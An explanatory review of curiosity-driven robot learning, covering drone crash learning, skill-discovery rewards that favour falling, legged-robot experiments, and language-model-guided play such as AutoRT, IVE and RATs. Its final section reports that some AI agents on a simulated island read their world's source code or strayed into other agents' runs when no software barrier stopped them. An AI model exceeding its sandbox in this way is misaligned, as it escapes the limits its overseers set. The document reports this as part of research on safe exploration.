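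The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby model with a hull that protected its rotors. Gandhi and colleagues write that the hulls were cheap and easy to replace, so even a catastrophic failure had a negligible cost. They do not say how many they replaced. In *Drone Uses AI and 11,500 Crashes to Learn How to Fly*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Ackerman writes that the upkeep consisted of changing the batteries and occasionally the hull. He adds that the drone flew slowly, which must have made the impacts gentler.

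Keeping the batteries charged was probably more work than maintaining the hulls. One charge lasts about five minutes in flight, so 40 hours of flying would have taken about 480 charges, with roughly 24 crashes per charge.

A filter like Kurt3D's might have prevented many of these crashes, since a robot learns little from another bare wall after the first few hundred. The hulls were cheap, so the group had little reason to add one.

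A robot can also learn a useful rule from a single collision. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes control programs and turns its mistakes into rules for later programs. One robot, the RB-Y1, hit a cabinet with the back of its base while turning on the spot. After that, before each move, the agent worked out which patch of floor the base would pass over. Another time, lifting a bucket while squatting overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot. The operator suggested standing up first, and the agent kept that as a rule too. The agent could write down how to avoid both mistakes, whereas the drone had to learn from images what an obstacle looks like.

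### Rewarding behaviours that differ

Walking robots have more joints that can break than a hobby drone, and no hull to protect them. The usual curiosity method for legged robots can also reward them for falling.

This method, skill discovery, rewards a robot for learning a set of behaviours that differ from one another and have predictable effects. The program gives the robot a code, z, which may be just a pair of numbers, and the robot learns a behaviour for each code. Meanwhile, a model learns to predict what will happen next under each code. In the version that Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, ran on real robots, the reward is essentially

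r = ln q(s′|s, z) − ln[(1/L) Σ q(s′|s, zᵢ)]

Here, s is the robot's current state, s′ is the next state, and q is the probability the model gave to s′. The sum covers L codes picked at random. The first term is high when the robot's own code made the outcome predictable. Subtracting the second term lowers the reward if other codes would have led to the same outcome.

Suppose there are only four codes and the sum covers all of them. The probabilities are invented.

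| Behaviour under the robot's code | Probability of the outcome under this code | Under each of the other three | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks forward, as it does under every code | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Flails at random, as it does under every code | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Walks forward, and no other code does this | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.21 |
| Falls on its left side, and no other code does this | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 |

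The fall earns the most reward because the robot can repeat it reliably and no other code leads to it. Falls to the right and onto its back could become two more skills. The formula has no term for damage, so it doesn't penalize a fall relative to a walk. Another part of the design would have to exclude falling.

How long a fallen robot keeps earning reward depends on the version. With the formula above, a robot that lies helpless will be in the same position a moment later whatever its code, so its reward drops to zero. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) instead rewards states that reveal which code the robot is following. If only one code makes the robot lie on its left side, the robot keeps earning reward for as long as it lies there.

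That paper also describes a half-cheetah, a simulated running figure, that learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, but also to flip and fall over. A simulated hopper learned to dive. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) describes a cheetah robot that earlier methods taught to roll in all directions, because rolling increased the variety of its skills.

According to *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), methods that try to cover every possible state are also hard to keep out of hazardous areas such as pitfalls. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) criticizes earlier methods more broadly for tending to produce dangerous skills, and lists limits set in advance by the user as one remedy.

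Another way to protect the hardware is to finish training the program before putting it on the robot. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) used skill discovery to train a program to crawl, climb and even jump off vertical walls. They then transferred it to a real four-legged robot, which leapt over a gap.

### Three robots that learned on their own legs

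Sharma and colleagues trained two small D'Kitty robots. The other two projects came from one laboratory at Imperial College London and used quality-diversity methods, which build a collection of different behaviours that each do well on a chosen measure. Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, used a 3D-printed robot called Qutee. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, ran a program called URSA on a Unitree A1, a commercial robot. All three types of robot have four legs and 12 joints.

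| | D'Kitty | Qutee | Unitree A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the robot | 20 hours over three days, including maintenance | Up to 2 hours per run | 5 hours of data |
| Skills | A continuous range of directions, using at least two gaits | Walks that end in different places | A collection of 4,096 entries, with a target of 512 distinct skills |
| Falls | 1 in 20 test runs, no count for training | No count | No count |
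| Human help | Standing the robots up, maintenance, oversight | None during a successful run | Returning the robot to its arena |
| Hardware failures | Loose screws and some replaced motors, no count | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Limits on posture and power | Attempt ended at a tilt of 25 degrees, motors limited to about half power | Narrower joint ranges | Posture score above 0.7 |
| Limits on area | A walled square, initially 4 m on each side | A circle of 0.75 m radius | A marked-out arena |

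None of these papers reports that a physical robot learned falling as a skill. Their methods guard against falling beforehand, so the direct evidence that a diversity reward can produce falls comes from simulation.

### Twenty hours with D'Kitty

The D'Kitty robots learned to stay upright within the first hour, because a fall ended the attempt early. For the next few hours, they moved more or less at random. They developed a regular gait after five or six hours, and by about 16 hours they could walk reliably in different directions. In the final test, Sharma and colleagues ran randomly chosen skills for ten seconds each, and the robot travelled 2.2 metres on average.

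Two design choices discouraged falling: the tilt limit and a reward that depended only on the robot's position on the floor. Under that reward, falling left and falling right would have counted as different skills only if they left the robot in different places. Moving across the floor was the main way to get reward, so the designers had a large influence on the result even though they never specified a gait. When Sharma and colleagues say that the gaits emerged without any rewards, they mean rewards designed for a task.

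The robots collected about 300,000 steps at ten steps per second, or a little over eight hours of movement, so much of the 20 hours probably went on resets, repairs and other pauses. The group wrote a standing-up movement, but it was slow and did not work from every position. They also tried having the program wait until a person had stood the robot up, but the program sometimes started a new attempt too early.

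Sharma and colleagues write that random exploration was hard on the robots. Screws needed tightening and motors sometimes needed replacing, although limiting the motors' power prevented them from failing. This is unusually direct evidence of wear during intrinsically rewarded exploration. But the paper does not give the number of motors replaced or compare the wear with that of ordinary walking, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed to it.

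As the robots got better at walking, they became more likely to meet and collide. From about two-fifths of the way through, the group kept only one robot in the area. Halfway through, they enlarged the area as far as they could. The robot still ran out of room, so they shortened each attempt from 200 steps to 100, then 80, then 60. The shortest attempts began to harm learning, and the group stopped there while the reward was still rising.

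Each D'Kitty trailed three cables, which were held up by an overhead support and restrained its movement. Sharma and colleagues think this restraint encouraged the robot to learn simpler, more reliable movements and more than one gait.

### Fewer trials on a real robot

Qutee provides physical evidence of the kind of saving that Uğur and colleagues had looked for in simulation. Its program learned a model of how the robot moves and tried new walks in the model first. The robot then ran only the walks that should keep it in a safe area and were likely to end somewhere new, for five seconds each.

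Smith and colleagues compared this program with a version that had no model and tried every new walk physically. Each ran four times, for two hours each time. The program with the model averaged 600 trials per run, 57 per cent fewer than the other version's 1,400. Both found about the same variety of walks, and their best walks were equally good, although the version without a model may have reached this level before its last trial. Having fewer trials reduced wear and risk but didn't save time, because the program spent much of the two hours training its model and making predictions.

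The area limit mattered even more. Qutee explored inside a circle with a radius of half a metre, and if it left, the program chose a walk from its collection to bring it back. Versions without this return rule averaged only about 100 five-second trials, or about eight minutes of walking, before the robot went beyond 0.75 metres and the run ended. Predicting which walks were safe helped only slightly without the return rule.

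To prevent damage, the group limited every joint so that the legs could not hit the body, and limited the hips further so that the robot was less likely to turn over. These limits applied to every walk, including the ten random ones at the start of each run, before the model had learned anything.

### A posture limit with some slack

Grillotti and colleagues name falling as an example of a skill that can damage a robot, and URSA excludes it in two ways. Its program never stores a state from a badly tilted posture in its collection of skills, so falling does not become something to practise. It also gives every posture a cost

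c = 0.7 − u

where u is a score for how upright the robot is. The expected sum of future costs must not rise above zero. When the program predicts that it will, it gives more weight to staying upright and less to speed and to the skill it is practising.

In this form, the limit allows some falling. Suppose u is 1 when the robot stands and 0 when it lies on its side. Standing then has a cost of −0.3 and lying has a cost of 0.7. If later costs counted as much as earlier ones, a robot that stood 70 per cent of the time and lay down the other 30 per cent would have an average cost of zero. For another experiment, on walking at chosen speeds, the group used a cost that never goes below zero, so time upright could not make up for time on the floor. In the first experiment, the rule on stored skills and a reward for staying upright gave additional protection against falling.

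URSA is also less purely driven by curiosity than the D'Kitty program. It rewards forward speed and, according to the paper, has no specific reward for finding new skills. The variety comes from how the program stores skills. When the collection is full and a new skill is added, the program deletes whichever skill is closest to another, so the remaining ones spread out.

The figure of 512 skills is a setting for how different two skills must be, not a count of observed gaits. In simulation, the skills ranged from a gait with the body close to the ground to brisk walking, and some hardly moved the robot. Their average leg positions covered a range about four times as wide as the range for two comparison programs.

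This variety helped when parts of the robot stopped working. Grillotti and colleagues disabled joints or whole legs and let the robot try up to eight of its skills to find one that still worked. In three of five such tests on the physical robot, with two runs per program, URSA did better than a program that had learned a single way of walking. The paper does not report whether anything broke during the five hours of training.

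## Robots whose play is proposed by language and vision models

Some newer robots start with a pretrained model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images that cups stack, drawers slide and knives are sharp. By contrast, the drone had to crash to learn what an obstacle looks like, and the iCub had to bump into a cup before it could learn to topple one. Based on the scene, the model proposes something to try, and the system usually runs a second prompt to check the proposal before the robot moves. A record of past attempts helps the model avoid proposing the same things again.

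A disagreement reward depends on the robot's own predictions, but in the newer systems a task or arrangement counts as new if its description matches nothing in memory. This treats novelty as rarity, and what counts as rare depends on what the description leaves out.

### AutoRT in four office buildings

Google DeepMind ran the first large deployment. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes 53 robots that made about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months, with more than 20 running at once at the peak. Each robot had a wheeled base, one arm and a camera on its head.

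A robot first drove to a spot likely to have objects. A vision-language model described the scene in words and named five objects in it. A language model used this text to list possible tasks. Given a second prompt, the language model either rejected each task or assigned it to one of three methods: a scripted picking movement, a person operating the robot remotely, or a learned control program called RT-2. The system chose among the accepted tasks at random.

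| Method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% |
| Remote operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

About 95 per cent of the attempts were therefore scripted picks. AutoRT was also not curiosity-driven in the strict sense. It scored each attempt afterwards by how much its images differed from earlier ones, but did not use the score to choose tasks.

In a small trial, the robot announced this score aloud, and the person supervising it rearranged the room between attempts to raise the score. The rooms ended up with crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on chairs. A score for visual variety can evidently reward disorder even when a person is pursuing it.

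### What the filter caught

Both prompts included a list of rules that the group called a robot constitution. The general rules, adapted from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, required the robot to avoid injuring people, protect itself and obey orders, in that order of priority. The specific rules excluded tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book, and tasks that needed two arms. In one test, the filter rejected cutting paper with scissors because scissors are sharp, and moving a table because it was too heavy.

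Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposals from 64 scenes by hand and judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible. The filter rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable proposals. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all meant for remote operators, who refused them. The prompt for operators' tasks required them to be complex and creative. The published count doesn't separate dangerous tasks from merely impossible ones.

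The group also set up five difficult scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. The table shows how many proposals were acceptable before and after a filter that included the rules.

| Prompt for proposing tasks | Acceptable before filtering | Acceptable after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 13 of 15 |
| Had no rules | 9 of 50 | 8 of 14 |
| Had the rules | 35 of 50 | 25 of 30 |

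With the rules in both prompts, one in six of the tasks that passed the filter was still unacceptable, and the filter also discarded ten acceptable ones. Without the rules in its prompt, the filter caught at most 29 per cent of the unacceptable tasks.

The group therefore relied on physical limits and people as well. A robot had to stay within a set area, and it paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold. Anyone could stop it with a button. Staff removed unsafe objects beforehand. Unless the area was fenced off, someone had to keep each robot in sight, and one person usually watched three to five of them. Staff also scattered toys, drink cans and other items around some of the rooms each day, so people partly decided what the robots would find.

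### Imagine, Verify, Execute

In the system of Lee, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine, Verify, Execute*, novelty does determine what the robot tries. Their program, IVE, controlled a UR5e arm with a two-finger gripper at a table. It used GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, in the following loop:

1. The model turns the camera image into a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them. The only relations are "near" and "stacked on".
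2. The program retrieves similar graphs from its memory of earlier scenes.
3. The model proposes a graph that is not among them, and a short series of moves to produce it.
4. A second prompt predicts what the moves would do and looks for unstable stacks, clutter and objects out of reach. If it rejects the plan, it gives a reason, and the model plans again.
5. The arm carries out the moves with ready-made picking and placing tools, and the program stores the new graph.

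In the paper's example, the model proposes putting a cup on a tray that already holds a block. The check rejects this as unstable and suggests removing the block first.

These graphs omit most of what happens on a table. A cup lying on its side can have the same relations as an upright one, so toppling it may not count as new. A flickering light wouldn't count either, because no relation describes brightness. But errors in the descriptions could create a different noise trap. If the model labels two blocks "near" in one image and not in the next, the memory stores a new arrangement even though nothing has moved.

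Lee and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct graphs and by calculating the entropy of the robot's visits to them:

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of visits that went to graph s. A robot that visits four arrangements equally often scores 1.39, while one that makes 97 per cent of its visits to one arrangement and 1 per cent to each of the other three scores 0.17. The group built the graphs for this measurement separately from IVE's own, so the score did not rely on IVE's descriptions.

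In simulation, IVE's entropy was 4.1 to 7.8 times that of learning programs rewarded for unfamiliar observations. One of these used random network distillation, the method that had scrambled the beads in the three-fingered hand experiment. IVE also did better than a human expert using the same tools, though the two were about equal for the first 50 moves. The group suggests that the expert gradually forgot which arrangements had already appeared. On the real arm, IVE did slightly worse than the expert.

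The comparison with the learning programs favours IVE, which started with what a pretrained model had learned about objects and with ready-made tools for moving them. A better control is a program that picked among the same tools at random, and it found fewer than half as many arrangements as IVE. Removing IVE's memory cut the number of arrangements by 22 per cent, and replacing the model's proposals with simple rules cut it by 27 per cent, while removing the check made less difference.

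The paper doesn't report how many plans were rejected, so it is unclear how often the check kept the real arm from carrying out a bad one. As simpler precautions, the program kept every arm position inside the workspace, lifted objects clear of the others before moving them, and released stacked objects about 1 cm above their support. The prompt also told the model not to move objects near the boundary any further outwards. The disagreement reward used on the Sawyer arm included nothing equivalent, and that arm sometimes cleared all the objects off its table.

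Most of the failures the group describes involved perception or speed. The vision software could miss hidden or unfamiliar objects, and the model took time to respond. The arm could also do only what its hand-written tools allowed.

### Play in simulation, tests on a real robot

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote the robot's control programs as well as its tasks. All the play took place in simulation, with 50 rounds in each of two environments. A physical robot was used only to test the skills afterwards.

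The system, called RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), divides the work among several prompts. One generates a handful of tasks, and a formula selects which to try. Others plan the task, write the code, check it, judge each step from images and diagnose failures. The robot retries until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The system saves working code in a library of skills and records short written lessons from failures.

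For a task with one object and one skill, the formula is

score = 1/√(n + 1) × 4r(1 − r)

where n is the number of times the robot has tried that skill on that object, and r is a cautious estimate of the skill's success rate. The second factor is highest when r is one half. In round 15 of one run, the system chose among these proposals, all of them new combinations with n = 0:

| Proposal | r | Score |
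|---|---|---|
| Close the top drawer | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Put a black cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Lift a tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Pick up the black cloth | – | Vetoed |

That action was vetoed because the simulator set-up did not support it, not because it was dangerous. The system had also dropped a toilet from the list of possible targets because the robot couldn't reach it. The robot then failed four times to lift the tissue box, and the system drafted a new function to centre the robot's grip.

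This formula rewards moderate difficulty, not learning progress. If a slippery object stayed in the gripper half the time however much the robot practised, the second factor would remain at its maximum of 1. The score would fall only because the number of attempts grew. After eight tries it would be 0.33, and the drawer would become the better choice.

In simulation, another failure occurred when the program lowered the grasp by 3.5 cm while trying to lift a videocassette, which put the grasp below the table's surface. The system's diagnosis suggested lowering it by 1.5 or 2 cm instead. The code checker looked for problems such as syntax errors and endless loops, so it would not have caught the mistake. A real arm running the same code would have needed a safety layer to stop it pressing its fingers into the table.

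In one simulated environment, RATs had a success rate of 43.8 per cent on new tasks, compared with 23.2 per cent for a simpler code-writing program. Most of the gain came from better planning and checking, which reached 36.3 per cent without any play. The rate was 38.3 per cent with randomly chosen play added, and 44.3 per cent with play chosen by the formula instead. In the other environment, however, giving the library to the simpler program reduced its success rate at picking things up from 23 to 14 per cent.

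On the physical robot, Zhang and colleagues gave the library to the simpler program:

| Real-robot tasks | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube, put a cube in a bowl | 24 of 80 | 31 of 80 |
| Swap two cubes, close a drawer | 2 of 60 | 15 of 60 |

The first difference could easily be chance. The second is too large for that, although the robot still failed three times out of four.

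### Mostly ordinary tasks

These systems rarely proposed unusual contact with objects. AutoRT mainly picked things up because the group had assigned most attempts to a picking script. IVE rearranged objects because it had tools for little else. RATs had more freedom, but "pull" and "lift" were still the most common of the seven task types in its 49 recorded proposals. The objects were more varied than the actions. In the ten tasks before the tissue box, the simulated robot tried to lift a lever, a sandal, a button, a toothpaste tube, a clothes iron and a videocassette, pulled two other objects and closed drawers twice. The prompts led the models to describe ordinary actions in playful wording, such as "I wonder what happens if".

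The formula made the system still more cautious. It assigned a success rate of 0.05 to any task without a matching skill, which gives a score of at most 0.19. A new object combined with a skill that worked 90 per cent of the time scored nearly twice that. The system was therefore more likely to close another drawer than to attempt a task for which it had no skill.

### Should anyone call it play?

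In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) investigated this question in simulation, without a physical robot. In each of 13 runs, they connected an AI coding assistant to a body on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and left it there for 30 hours without a task. They restored the island every hour but let the assistant keep its written notes.

The researchers looked for four signs of play, based on classic studies of play: rules the player invents, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity for its own sake. They found all four. One agent challenged itself to hop round a ring of eight blocks without touching the ground. Another cancelled its juggling record after working out that the catches had been too quick to be real, then tried again under stricter rules.

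The agents also learned. When the group later asked agents to build as many five-block towers as they could, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of 13 new agents. Erasing one technique from an agent's notes cut its average from six towers to two. Six agents discovered that they could throw a block much higher while jumping, which the island's designers had not known.

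The agents' instructions are one reason to doubt that this was play. A file told each agent that it was naturally curious and "You get bored easily", and whenever it stopped, an automatic message urged it to continue. Because of this concern, the group ran five more agents without the file. Another language model identified and scored the episodes of play, and it may have counted playful descriptions as playful behaviour too readily. One agent made a different ground pattern in each of 25 sessions by checking its notes for shapes it had not yet built. This is repetition with variation, but a language model would also extend a list this way.

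Cloos and colleagues answer that memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the agents gained useful knowledge of a world they had never seen. This is good evidence of learning, but people also learn at work, so it doesn't settle whether the activity was play. The group leaves open whether the agents enjoy anything. "Play" describes the behaviour in the hopping game reasonably well, but it fits the physical robots less well, at least by the fourth sign, because IVE was instructed to find new arrangements and RATs practised to do better on later tasks.

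The island also shows how much the available actions matter. The agents were able to throw things and did so. One threw the ring gently, then harder, and lost it in the sea until the next hourly reset. In early runs without a software barrier, some agents read the source code of their world or strayed into other agents' runs. Cloos and colleagues recommend playgrounds built for safe exploration, and give a factory as an example of a place where a robot should not improvise.
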